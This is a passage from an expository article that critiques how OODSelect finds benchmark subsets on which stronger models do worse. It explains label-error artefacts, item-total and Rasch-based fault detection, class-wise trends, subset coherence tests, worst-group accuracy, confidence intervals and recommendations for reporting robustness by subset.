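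But a search can surround a few label errors with examples on which all models score the same. Here is an invented benchmark of 10,000 images in two classes:

| Images | Number | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,500 | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary | 4,000 | 60% | 80% |
| Wrongly labelled | 500 | 40% | 20% |
| All images | 10,000 | 81% | 88% |
| Easy and wrongly labelled only | 6,000 | 95% | 93.3% |

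The last row shows a subset with 60% of the data and a falling trend. Only one in twelve of its images has a wrong label, but those images cause the whole trend. If the other models lie between these two, the correlation on the subset is close to −1.

Sanyal and colleagues found that wrong labels in the training data can also reverse a trend. In that case the models do get worse on the new source, whereas wrong labels in the test data only make them appear worse.

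### A statistic for finding faulty questions

Exam designers use the item-total correlation to look for faulty questions. It measures how strongly getting one question right correlates with the total score across test takers. Truong and colleagues apply it and two related statistics to benchmarks for language models. OODSelect's covariance for a single example is nearly the same quantity, with ID accuracy in place of the total score. When accuracy on the line holds, ID accuracy and the total score rank the models similarly, so the two statistics tend to pick out the same examples. In the invented matrix of four models and six photographs, only photos 5 and 6 have a negative item-total correlation (−0.90 and −0.52), and OODSelect should select the same pair.

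The argument that this correlation should be positive starts from the habit of summarising a model by its mean score. Suppose that this score captures everything the answers reveal about the model's ability, and that answers to different questions are independent once the ability is fixed. The probability that model i answers question j correctly must then have the form

$$P(Z_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

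where θ_i is the model's ability and b_j the question's difficulty. This is the Rasch model. Greater ability raises the chance of success on every question, so the covariance between any two questions can't be negative. If T is the total score, then

$$\text{Cov}(Z_j,T) = \text{Var}(Z_j) + \sum_{k\neq j}\text{Cov}(Z_j,Z_k) > 0.$$

A clearly negative item-total correlation therefore means that one of the assumptions is false. For example, the answer key may be wrong, or the test may measure more than one ability.

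To allow for several abilities, Truong and colleagues give each question a list of loadings λ_j, one per ability. A positive loading means that more of the ability helps, and a negative one means that it hurts. The covariance between two questions then has approximately the sign of

$$\lambda_j^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\lambda_k,$$

where Σ contains the variances and covariances of the abilities across models. Suppose one "ability" is recognising animals and another is relying on the background, and that they are independent and vary equally. The expression then has the same sign as the ordinary product of the two lists:

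| Photo | Loading on recognition | Loading on background | Product with "cow on grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cow on a beach | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Cow on grass, labelled "horse" | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The beach photo and the mislabelled photo both have a negative covariance with the ordinary one, so the sign doesn't distinguish them. But their loadings on recognition differ. If two models rely equally on the background, the one that recognises animals better will do better on the beach photo and worse on the mislabelled one. The rising trends of vision-language models, which didn't learn from the benchmark's own backgrounds, therefore fit the beach photo better than the mislabelled one.

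### How often low correlations identify faults

Truong and colleagues tested their approach on nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 language models for each. They ranked the questions by average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions. This statistic treats each right or wrong answer as the result of a hidden continuous score and estimates the correlation between the hidden scores. Reviewers, mostly subject experts, then examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. In the benchmark where the approach did best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty.

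For GSM8K, an earlier revision had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. All three statistics found these questions faster than simpler methods, but none found all of them. The expert also found 16 faulty questions that the earlier revision had missed. Such faults can greatly change a ranking. The language model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision and second from the top after it. When strong models answer almost every sound question correctly, the faulty ones can account for most of the remaining differences between them.

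The 84% is hard to interpret without knowing how many faults a random selection would contain. Among the first 100 questions of GSM8K, the team found about 30 faulty ones, 28 of them because of automatic grading errors such as rejecting "$7.00" when the answer key had "7". If the reviewers had also examined 50 random questions per benchmark, we could tell how much the statistic helps.

Some of the confirmed faults have causes other than wrong labels. In several subjects of MMLU, the multiple-choice test, models tend to choose "all of the above" when it is available, and it is usually correct. This shortcut is unrelated to the subject, but it makes models do unusually well on some hard questions. In a safety benchmark, a prompt in slang asks for a story about a "bird", meaning a woman, and models that take the word literally get better scores. The statistic finds questions that don't fit the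 rest of the test, but a reader still has to find out why.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) proposes another statistic for the same purpose, the signed isotonic R². Computing it for two questions starts with fitting the rising function that best predicts the result on one from the result on the other. The statistic is the share of variance that this function explains, with the sign of the overall relationship attached. A question's score is its average over all the other questions, and a low score is a reason to suspect the question.

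The team measured performance by AUC, here the probability that a faulty question ranks as more suspicious than a sound one:

| Statistic | High-school maths (MMLU) | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the total on the other questions | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Average tetrachoric correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Average ordinary correlation | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
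| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |

The new statistic is clearly better than item-total correlation only on high-school maths, where the average ordinary correlation is almost as good. The comparison probably favours correlation-based statistics in general, because Truong and colleagues found many of the known faults by reviewing questions with low correlations, and a faulty question that nobody has reviewed counts as sound.

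Despite its name, the signed isotonic R² can also miss falling trends. When two questions with right-or-wrong answers are negatively related, the best-fitting function that never falls is flat and explains nothing. Under the paper's definition, the pair scores 0, as unrelated questions would. Hardy and colleagues, however, expect wrong answer keys to produce negative values. They acknowledge that their method doesn't identify the cause of a misfit and may flag too many questions when a test measures several abilities. A benchmark with a strong shortcut is such a test, because success depends on both the intended skill and the shortcut.

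*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines the questions themselves instead of the pattern of answers, checking multiple-choice questions separately for shortcuts and writing errors. For shortcuts, it shows three language models only the answer options and asks each to pick one and guess the missing question. If a model picks the right option but guesses a different question, it has probably exploited a cue in the options. If it guesses the question too, it may have reasoned its way to the answer, so this doesn't count as a shortcut. For writing errors, a language model applies 19 rules from education research, such as having only one correct option. GPT-5's judgements matched those of human annotators in 82% of cases for shortcuts and 81% for writing errors. For a camera-trap photograph, the equivalent test would be to cover the animal and see whether a model still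 names it.

### Relabelling samples from inside and outside the subset

The most direct check on label errors is to relabel a random sample of the selected examples and a random sample of the rest. The annotators should see the two samples mixed, without the recorded labels, the models' predictions or any sign of which examples the search selected. They need the option to answer "can't tell", because some animals are barely visible at night. Relabeling tissue patches requires a pathologist, and relabeling X-rays requires a radiologist.

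The label error rate inside the subset isn't enough to identify the cause of the failures. A higher rate is inconclusive because the search tends to collect label errors even if the benchmark also contains a real shortcut. A low rate is inconclusive too. In the invented benchmark of 10,000 images, 8% of the selected labels are wrong, which many readers would consider harmless.

The decisive test is to remove the wrongly labelled examples from the relabelled sample and recompute the trend. In the invented benchmark, every model's accuracy on the remaining images would be 100%, and the trend would disappear. If the trend had come from a shortcut, it would remain. A sample of 200 selected images is enough to estimate an error rate of 8% to within about 4 percentage points, but it may be too small to show a weak trend, so one should confirm that the sample shows the falling trend before removing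 anything.

Salaudeen and colleagues don't report such a relabelling. They use the examples that most models get wrong as a baseline, and argue that label noise can't explain their results because the correlation on those examples is near zero. But the baseline can't show a trend where every model fails, and wrong labels could also produce the baseline's negative trends on the X-rays and at hospital 5.

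### Computing the trend within each class

A falling trend can also come from the point at which a model switches from one answer to another. A classifier for X-rays typically gives each image a score and answers "Finding" if the score is above a cut-off. At a hospital with different equipment, all scores may be a little higher, so the same cut-off produces more "Finding" answers. If the scores of better models rise more, their results could look like this:

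| Model | ID accuracy | "Finding" images | "No Finding" images | All images (half of each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 80% | 85% |

A search could select "No Finding" images and get a falling trend only because the better models answer "Finding" more readily, even though no group of patients has a misleading feature.

The solution is to compute the trend separately for each class within the selected subset. Lowering the cut-off can turn a "No Finding" answer into "Finding" but never the reverse, so it raises accuracy in one class and lowers it in the other. If accuracy falls in both classes, a shifted cut-off can't fully explain the drop.

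Salaudeen and colleagues don't report the trend within each class. Selection barely changed the class mix of the X-rays, but that isn't enough to rule out a cut-off effect. If 39% of the selected images are "No Finding", accuracy on them could fall by 10 points from the weakest model to the strongest while accuracy on the other 61% rises by 5 points. Accuracy on the whole subset would still fall by about 0.9 points.

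One could also correct the cut-offs before searching. This means setting each model's cut-off so that it outputs "Finding" for 62% of the new hospital's images, the true share, then rebuilding the correctness matrix and repeating the search. If the subset disappears, the failure was real but comparatively easy to repair, because a hospital can choose a new cut-off without retraining the model.

### Running the search on simulated data

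A further check, which Salaudeen and colleagues don't describe, would be to run the same search on data that contain no shortcut by construction. The Rasch model can supply such data:

1. Fit the Rasch model to the OOD results to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each example.
2. Use these estimates to generate an artificial correctness matrix of the same size.
3. Keep the real ID accuracies and run the complete search, with the same subset sizes and the same division of the models into search, validation and test groups.
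4. Repeat this with new random numbers, and record the largest subset that satisfies the −0.3 rule each time.

In the simulated data, a more able model is more likely to get any given example right. As long as ID accuracy rises with the fitted ability, any falling trends the search finds are due to chance and should mostly disappear on the test models. The outcome is almost certain for the clearest X-ray results, so the simulation would be more useful for a borderline case such as PACS.

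The simulation is more informative if it also includes label errors. If relabelling finds that 5% of the labels in a two-class task are wrong, one can swap the 0s and 1s in a random 5% of the artificial columns and then run the search. This shows how large a subset label errors alone could produce at that rate. Real label errors may be concentrated on difficult examples, so it makes sense to simulate that case too. If the real subset is much larger than the simulated one, or its trend much steeper, the benchmark must contain something besides one ability and random label errors.

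### What the selected examples have in common

Even if the labels are correct and the trend falls within each class, the selected examples could still be a collection of unrelated mistakes. Salaudeen and colleagues call their subsets "semantically coherent", meaning that the examples share some meaningful property. Their main test doesn't address this, because it holds out models rather than examples, and new models would also have trouble with a mislabelled photograph.

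They also measure how much the subsets of different sizes overlap. For two subsets A and B, the Jaccard index is the number of examples in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

They average the Jaccard index over neighbouring sizes and rescale it so that random subsets score 0 and perfectly nested ones score 1. In an invented example, subsets of 1,000 and 1,250 of the 6,122 photographs at camera L46 share 900 photographs, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.67. Random subsets of these sizes would have an index of about 0.10 and nested ones 0.80, so the rescaled value is 0.81.

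The overlap was greater than chance on every dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues take this as support for coherence where a dataset has no recorded attributes, but it only shows that the search gives stable results. Sorting the examples by their covariance with ID accuracy and taking the first 1,000 and then the first 1,250 would produce perfectly nested subsets, even if every entry in the matrix were a coin toss. Running the search on two separate halves of the models and comparing the results would be a better test of stability, but it still wouldn't show whether the subsets are meaningful.

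#### Bobcats

The photographs from L46 offer more direct evidence, which suggests that daylight is a spurious feature here. In the examples Salaudeen and colleagues show, the excluded bobcats are in the centre of the picture in daylight, like those in the training data. The selected ones are partly hidden or photographed in infrared at night.

A few photographs can suggest this idea but not test it. Hidden animals and night-time pictures are difficult for most classifiers, but the claim requires that better models do worse on them. Checking this would be fairly easy, because infrared photographs have almost no colour and a short program could probably find them among all 6,122. One could then compare their share inside and outside the subset, and compute the trend on all infrared bobcat photographs, whether selected or not.

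#### Chest X-rays

Salaudeen and colleagues find statistically significant differences between the selected X-rays and the full set in patients' sex, race, the combination of sex and ethnicity, support devices, and "Pleural Other", a label for certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs. The share of "Pleural Other" is 68% in the subset of 55,000 images and 61% in the full set.

Statistical significance means little with so many images, because even a difference of one percentage point is far larger than chance would produce. The size of the difference is also hard to judge, because a trait can be at most about 1.3 times (1/0.77) as common in a subset that holds 77% of the data as in the full set. "Pleural Other" is 1.1 times as common. Comparing the selected images with those left out is more informative. If both percentages refer to all images, the share among the 16,433 images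 left out must be about 38%, compared with 68% among the selected images.

The percentages can't all refer to the same images. In the subset, 39% of the images are "No Finding" and 68% are "Pleural Other". These add up to 107%, but an image with a pleural condition should not count as "No Finding". The "Pleural Other" figures may include only images with an explicit yes-or-no label for that condition. That group could be much smaller, in which case the 38% would be wrong.

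The paper also states that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, including the heart). A higher share of such patients in the subset doesn't establish this. Accuracy on the selected images of these patients might stay flat or even rise as overall performance improves, while the fall comes from other patients. Computing the trend on every image with the condition would test the claim directly, and it requires only the existing labels and the correctness matrix. To test whether the selected images share a meaningful trait, the subset of 10,000 images would be a better choice than the one of 55,000, because its correlation is −0.99 and a trait could be up to seven times as common in it as in the full set.

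#### Generated descriptions

Salaudeen and colleagues tried to generate descriptions automatically for three datasets of photographs and drawings. A vision-language model captioned the images, a language model listed possible differences between two groups, and an image-text model ranked them. The resulting descriptions included "frost" and "motion blur" for Terra Incognita, "extreme weather conditions" for the PACS sketches, and "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, which consists of ordinary photographs. The researchers call the results "relatively inconsistent" and say that the descriptions don't capture links between features and labels.

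The set-up may be partly responsible. According to the appendix, the procedure compared 200 selected images with 200 ID images, not with OOD images the search had left out. So for PACS, it compared sketches with photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the most obvious difference would be the drawing style that all the OOD images share. The instructions also gave "unusual lighting conditions" and "visual distortions" as examples of good answers, which may have influenced the proposals. As with automatic slice descriptions, a phrase can fit the images without explaining the errors.

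A selection that nobody can describe well isn't necessarily arbitrary, however. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have so far been unable to see. A shortcut based on such a feature would be real, but nobody could describe it by looking at the images.

### Predicting membership on unseen examples

A stronger test of shared structure would hold out examples as well as models, and it wouldn't require a description in words:

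1. Divide the OOD examples at random into two halves. Keep near-copies in the same half, such as photographs of one animal taken seconds apart or X-rays of one patient.
2. Run OODSelect on one half, using the search models.
3. Train a classifier to predict from the image alone whether the search selected it.
4. Apply this classifier to the other half and take the images it considers most likely to belong to the subset.
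5. Compute the trend on those images, using the test models.

If the selected images share a visible property that causes better models to fail, the classifier can learn to recognise it, and the trend should also be low on the new half. If they are scattered mistakes or random label errors, the classifier has nothing to learn, and the new images would show about the same trend as a random sample.

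Imperfect predictions weaken the result. Suppose a quarter of the images in the new half have the harmful property. On these, accuracy falls by 0.2 points for each extra point of ID accuracy, and on the others it rises by 0.6. A random sample then has a slope of +0.40. If 60% of the images the classifier chooses have the property, their slope is +0.12, and it becomes negative only when more than 75% have it. A slope that is positive but well below that of a random sample is partial evidence for a shared property. The classifier may instead have chosen images that are easy or impossible for every model, which have a flat trend for a different reason.

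The test doesn't replace relabelling or checking the trend within each class, because some label errors are systematic. If annotators had regularly labelled coyotes at night as dogs, a classifier could learn to recognise those pictures, and the falling trend would carry over to the new half. A trend caused by a shifted cut-off could carry over too, because the classifier could learn to recognise "No Finding" images. It is best to run the test separately within each class and to relabel some of the images chosen from the new half.

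### Correlations that help on average

Even when the images share a property and their labels are correct, people can disagree about what counts as "spurious". Salaudeen and colleagues discuss an objection, which they credit to Wenzel and colleagues (2022), that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in the new data as a whole. On this view, a model at a new hospital is right to use any feature that raises its accuracy there, and the images on which the feature misleads it are just exceptions.

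Salaudeen and colleagues reply that average accuracy is too narrow a measure of harm. An association between occupation and gender, for example, may appear in both the training and test data because it is widespread in society. A model that relies on it can do well on the new source overall, so the association looks harmless, but the model does worse on people who don't fit it.

The objection is strongest against a subset selected using only the models' results, because any imperfect clue is wrong for some examples. If an animal's shape identifies its species in 95% of photographs, models that rely more on shape may do worse on the other 5%, yet shape isn't a spurious feature in any useful sense. The reply is more convincing when one can describe the affected group without looking at the models' errors, as with pneumothorax patients who have no chest drain. A hospital can recognise such patients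 and decide how much accuracy on them matters. Salaudeen and colleagues don't give a comparable description of the patients in the 55,000 selected X-rays.

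## Reporting robustness by subset

If a report doesn't explain how researchers chose the examples in a subset, readers can misjudge the subset's accuracy even when the labels are correct and the trend is clear. Robustness reports already include several figures besides overall accuracy, but each is incomplete.

### What DomainBed and WILDS report

For each DomainBed dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz average a method's accuracy over the left-out domains. They run the whole study three times with new random settings, starting weights and data splits, and report the mean with its standard error. They also ask authors to state how they chose between versions of a model. Authors who used the left-out domain for this choice should say so, because a developer normally has no data from that domain.

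An average over domains lets a strong domain compensate for a weak one. On VLCS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare ordinary training with a 2019 method by Albuquerque and colleagues:

| Domain left out | Ordinary training | Albuquerque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| LabelMe | 63.3% | 67.6% |
| SUN09 | 72.2% | 69.4% |
| VOC2007 | 76.4% | 71.1% |
| Average | 77.4% | 75.9% |

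Ordinary training is 1.5 points better on average but 4.3 points worse on LabelMe, the hardest domain for both methods. The ranking therefore depends on whether one compares averages or LabelMe scores, though the results come from different experimental set-ups and don't establish which method is better. Stanford HAI's advice against averaging over datasets applies to domains too.

For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose a figure to suit each application:

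- **Tissue slides:** average accuracy at the new hospital.
- **Satellite images:** accuracy in the worst region of the world. In one of their examples, a model gets 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so the reported figure is 32.8%.
- **Amazon reviews:** the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers.
- **CivilComments:** the lowest true positive or true negative rate across the eight identity groups.

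Average accuracy at a hospital can rise while accuracy falls for many of its patients. The worst-region figure doesn't change when a model gets worse in every other region, unless one of them becomes the new worst. The 10th percentile doesn't measure how badly the model does for the reviewers below it, so a model that fails completely for 5% of reviewers can score as well as one that fails for none. The CivilComments figure covers only the listed identity groups, so it would not reveal a problem with sarcastic comments, for example.

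### Worst-group accuracy

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. They describe worst-group accuracy as the accepted gold standard for this kind of test and examine its limits. The groups usually combine a class with an attribute, such as landbirds on water backgrounds.

Each such group contains only one class, so its accuracy is the share of its members that the model recognises, and doesn't count false alarms on other groups. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct.

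An invented test with 100 ill and 900 healthy patients shows how this can happen. The two classes are the groups:

| Model | Ill patients found | Healthy patients cleared | Worst-group accuracy | Precision for "ill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 31% |

Model B has much better worst-group accuracy, but more than two thirds of its alarms are false. A hospital might still prefer it, depending on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary follow-up. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured precision, calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy) and several other quantities.

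Worst-group accuracy can also depend on very few examples. On NICO++, an image dataset with 60 classes and six attributes, two methods scored 33.3% and another scored 25.0% in each of three runs. These simple fractions suggest that the worst groups had very few test images, in which case a single image could change the score by many points.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on when training stops. Across six datasets, stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best reached during training. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, reduced this gap to 1.8 points. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, the gaps were 30.9 and 0.4 points, respectively. A worst-group figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the stopping rule.

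Two benchmark projects from 2026 also give readers more than one average. OODBench has hard and easier sets, and *Who Defines "Best"?* has adjustable weights. Neither project tests whether better models do worse on part of the data.

### Three kinds of subset

A report can contain subsets from three sources, and they support different claims:

| Subset | Example | Claim it can support | Evidence needed |
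|---|---|---|---|
| Group named in advance | Comments that mention Muslims | The model has this accuracy on this group | Enough test examples from the group |
| Slice found from one model's errors | Spanish reviews | This model is weak on this kind of input | New examples of the same kind |
| Subset selected for an inverse trend | 40,000 chest X-rays | Among these models, those with higher ID accuracy tend to do worse on these examples | Models that the search didn't use |

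A group named in advance gives the most straightforward figure because nobody looked at the results before defining it. A slice can reveal a problem nobody thought to list, but it may not exist in another model. An inverse trend only describes how models compare.

Confusing these claims leads to exaggeration, such as the statement in Jarvis that the best model could be the worst for up to 75% of new data.

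### Why accuracy on a chosen subset is too low

If researchers choose a subset because a model fails on it, the model's accuracy on that subset will usually understate its accuracy on similar examples. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on any photograph, and someone sorts 2,000 test photographs into 40 groups of 50 by an irrelevant property, such as the last digits of the file name. By chance alone, the worst group will have an accuracy of about 67% on average. The model's expected accuracy on new photographs with the same final digits is still 80%.

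The bias grows with the number of subsets the search can choose from. If the search can choose individual photographs instead of whole groups, it can pick 50 that the model got wrong and report an accuracy of 0%.

Using separate data for discovery and confirmation removes the bias:

1. Divide the examples at random before looking at any results, keeping near-copies together.
2. Search for a weak group in the discovery data.
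3. Write down a rule that decides membership without the model's results, such as "infrared photographs of bobcats".
4. Apply the rule to the confirmation data and report the accuracy there.

The confirmation accuracy is a fair estimate for whatever group the rule defines, even if the rule is a poor one. Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each step. If researchers keep testing revised rules on the confirmation data, those data become part of the search and no longer give a fair estimate. For a similar reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow only 20 evaluations per algorithm on a test domain when choosing settings on it. They mention adding random noise to each reported accuracy as an alternative.

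With OODSelect, one can hold out models, examples or both. Salaudeen and colleagues hold out models:

| Trend measured on | What a falling trend would support |
|---|---|
| Search models, selected examples | Very little, since the search looked for this result |
| New models, selected examples | Similar models also follow the trend on these examples |
| Search models, new examples | The trend extends to this kind of example, at least for these models |
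| New models, new examples | Similar models follow the trend on this kind of example |

Results of the second kind are enough to support a claim about a fixed test set. A claim about future patients at the new hospital also requires new examples, and so requires a way to tell which patients belong to the subset.

### Small groups and many comparisons

Suppose a classifier is right on 88% of all X-rays but on only 30 of 40 from one group of patients, or 75%. The Wilson interval gives a range of true accuracies compatible with such a result. For an observed accuracy p on n examples, it is

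$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from 60% to 86%. This excludes 88%, so the group looks like a real weakness. With 4,000 patients and the same observed accuracy, the interval would be only 74% to 76%.

Suppose the report covers 16 groups and this one stood out only because it had the lowest accuracy. If every group had the same true accuracy, 16 independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm 56% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises z to about 2.96. The interval then runs from 52% to 89%, which now includes 88%. The group may still be weak, but 40 patients aren't enough to show that it is.

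Worst-group accuracy has the same problem even when researchers name every group in advance, because they choose the lowest result after seeing the data. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 16 groups with 100 examples each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 73%. Adding more small groups lowers this figure further, even though the model hasn't changed. A report should therefore give every group's size and interval alongside the minimum.

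The Bonferroni correction works for a list of 16 groups but not for OODSelect, because dividing the significance threshold by the number of possible subsets would make it too small for any result to meet. Fresh data avoid this problem because they require only one test, on the subset that the search has already chosen.

### When unequal accuracy comes from the data

A real difference between groups isn't always a fault in the model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a model that makes the best possible use of its inputs will generally perform differently across groups. Salaudeen and colleagues refer readers to this paper, which Salaudeen co-wrote, for guidance on interpreting subset results.

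Suppose a disease is present in 5% of patients whose chest X-rays look clear, 95% of those whose X-rays show obvious signs of it and 40% of those whose X-rays are ambiguous. The best possible classifier is right for 95% of patients in the first two groups and 60% in the third. If 10% of younger patients and 50% of older patients have ambiguous X-rays, the best possible accuracy is 91.5% for younger patients and 77.5% for older ones. More training data wouldn't close this gap, but a better scanner might.

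Pfohl and colleagues distinguish several ways in which groups can differ:

| Difference between groups | In the X-ray example | What can explain unequal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Older patients have more ambiguous images, but each kind of image means the same in both groups | The mix of inputs |
| Label shift | Disease is more common in older patients but looks the same | How common each label is |
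| Outcome shift | The same image means a higher risk in older patients | Neither of these alone |
| Presentation shift | The disease looks different in older patients | Neither of these alone |

The explanations for covariate and label shift apply to models that don't use the patient's group as an input. Under outcome or presentation shift, a model may need that input to make the best prediction. Even with it, the model's performance can differ between groups because the spread of risks differs.

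To test an explanation, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match a group in some variable V, such as the kind of image. If m is the performance measure, the remaining difference for group a is

$$T_a = \mathbb{E}[m \mid A=a] - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[P(A=a\mid V)\,m\big]}{P(A=a)}.$$

The first term is the group's own performance, and the second is the performance of the reweighted population. In the example, if half of the patients are older, overall accuracy is 84.5% and the older group's is 77.5%. Giving ambiguous images half of the total weight lowers overall accuracy to 77.5% as well, so T_a is zero and the mix of images explains the whole 7-point difference.

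T_a can be zero even when the model is poor. Suppose the model had seen few ambiguous images in training and got only 50% of them right instead of 60%. Accuracy would fall to 72.5% for both older patients and the reweighted population, so T_a would still be zero. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't separate a poor fit from unavoidable errors in such cases, so they recommend using it alongside ordinary results by group.

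They also tried the method on US census data. In predicting whether people had public health insurance, differences in the inputs generally didn't explain the gaps between racial and ethnic groups, and adding a person's group as an input improved predictions for nearly all groups. In predicting income, differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps, and adding the group helped less.

All of this assumes that the data represent the people the model will be used on. For example, if a hospital records the correct diagnosis only for patients whom doctors sent for further tests, a model can fit the records well and still be systematically wrong about everyone else. Pfohl and colleagues show that in such cases neither group-by-group results nor their own tests are reliable without explicit assumptions about how patients entered the data.

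The limits on possible accuracy matter even more for OODSelect, because its search uses the correct answers. The best possible model answers "Finding" for every patient with an obvious image, so it is wrong about the 5% of them who are healthy. A model that tosses a coin is right about half of these healthy patients. On a subset of such patients, better models would do worse, even though no model could recognise these patients from the image.

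But if a weaker model is more accurate on a whole recognisable group, such as infrared photographs, the stronger model clearly has room to improve there.

### The recommendations

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude with three recommendations for future research.

Running the selection on every new OOD benchmark is a reasonable check when many trained models are available, because the search takes little compute compared with training them. The maintainers of a benchmark with a public leaderboard, such as WILDS, could ask participants to submit their models' answers for every example and build up the correctness matrix over time. If the search finds no subset, that is only weak evidence that none exists, because the search sometimes misses them. Finding a subset would be a reason to inspect its labels and look for a property its examples share before attributing the failure to a shortcut.

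**Large selected subsets are worth using as evaluation targets in their own right.** A fixed list of examples makes results comparable between teams, but size is a poor reason to choose one subset over another. On the X-rays, the trend is far clearer on 40,000 images than on 55,000. Label errors are more dangerous in a target than in a diagnostic tool, because optimising for the subset would reward models that reproduce the errors. It would be safer to clean the labels first and keep part of the subset private.

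The subset also depends on the models used to find it. Vision-language models, for example, don't follow its falling trend. A report should therefore list the models' designs, training data and range of ID accuracies, and give the trend separately for models accurate enough to consider using. The team would need to repeat the search when a new type of model becomes common.

A developer with a single new model can't report a correlation, but they can compare the model's accuracy on the subset with the accuracy that the older models' trend line predicts at the same ID accuracy. If the line predicts 70% and the new model gets 78%, the new model has avoided some of the earlier models' errors, though this comparison alone doesn't show how.

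Designing methods that improve both average and subset robustness is a sensible goal, but both measures can improve while results get worse for many people. Suppose a new method gains 5 points on the 55,000 selected X-rays and loses 10 points on the remaining 16,433. Overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points, even though accuracy falls on nearly a quarter of the images. The report should therefore also include accuracy on the examples outside the subset.

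Accuracy can fall for a small group even when it rises across the subset. If accuracy falls by 20 points on 550 of the selected images and rises by 2 points on the rest, accuracy on the subset still rises by about 1.8 points. Results on large subsets therefore can't replace separate results for small groups that matter, such as patients with an untreated collapsed lung.

Progress may also depend on the kind of shift. Yang and colleagues tested DFR, which trains a network normally and then retrains its final classifier on balanced data. Without group labels, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on waterbirds, where the background is a known shortcut. On Living17, where the test images show subtypes of animals absent from training, it scored 26.3%, slightly below the 27.7% from normal training. The groups in both datasets were named in advance, so these results don't establish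 whether DFR would help on OODSelect's subsets.

### A report entry for the chest X-rays

The published results for the X-ray task would fill a report entry as follows. Each pair of correlations gives Pearson first and Spearman second:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | "Finding" or "No Finding" on 71,433 images from MIMIC-CXR |
| Models | 1,800 image classifiers: 1,080 for the search, 360 for validation, 360 for the final test |
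| Trend on the full set | 0.85 / 0.84 |
| Trend on 1,000 selected images | −0.93 / −0.87 |
| Trend on 10,000 | −0.99 / −0.99 |
| Trend on 40,000 | −0.97 / −0.98 |
| Trend on 55,000 | −0.46 / −0.32 |
| Trend on 60,000 | −0.02 / 0.18 |
| 95% interval for Pearson at 55,000 | −0.54 to −0.37, if the 360 test models are independent |
| Comparison with 40,000 random images | 0.84 / 0.83 |
| Comparison with the 40,000 hardest images | 0.64 / 0.71 |
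| Slope in accuracy points, inside and outside the subset | **Not reported** |
| Trend within each class | **Not reported** |
| Label audit | **Not reported** |
| Description | Differences in sex, race, support devices and "Pleural Other", but **no rule for recognising members** |
| Confirmation on new images | **Not reported** |
| Released material | Code and selected subsets |

The subset of 40,000 images would make the best headline result because it is large and shows a strong trend. Neither 40,000 random images nor 40,000 difficult images show a falling trend.

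The slope would be the most useful addition, and computing it requires only the correctness matrix and the ID accuracies. With invented numbers, the entry might read: "For each extra point of ID accuracy, accuracy falls by 0.3 points on the 40,000 selected images and rises by 1.2 points on the other 31,433." The slope on the full set would be about +0.36. A hospital could weigh these slopes against each other, but it couldn't do that with correlations.

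Computing the trend within each class wouldn't require new data either, whereas a label audit and confirmation on new images would take more work.

Each released list should also state its size, the models used in the search and the version of the labels, so that users can match it to the correct row of the results. Jarvis describes its release as containing "some identified subsets", so users should check which sizes are available.
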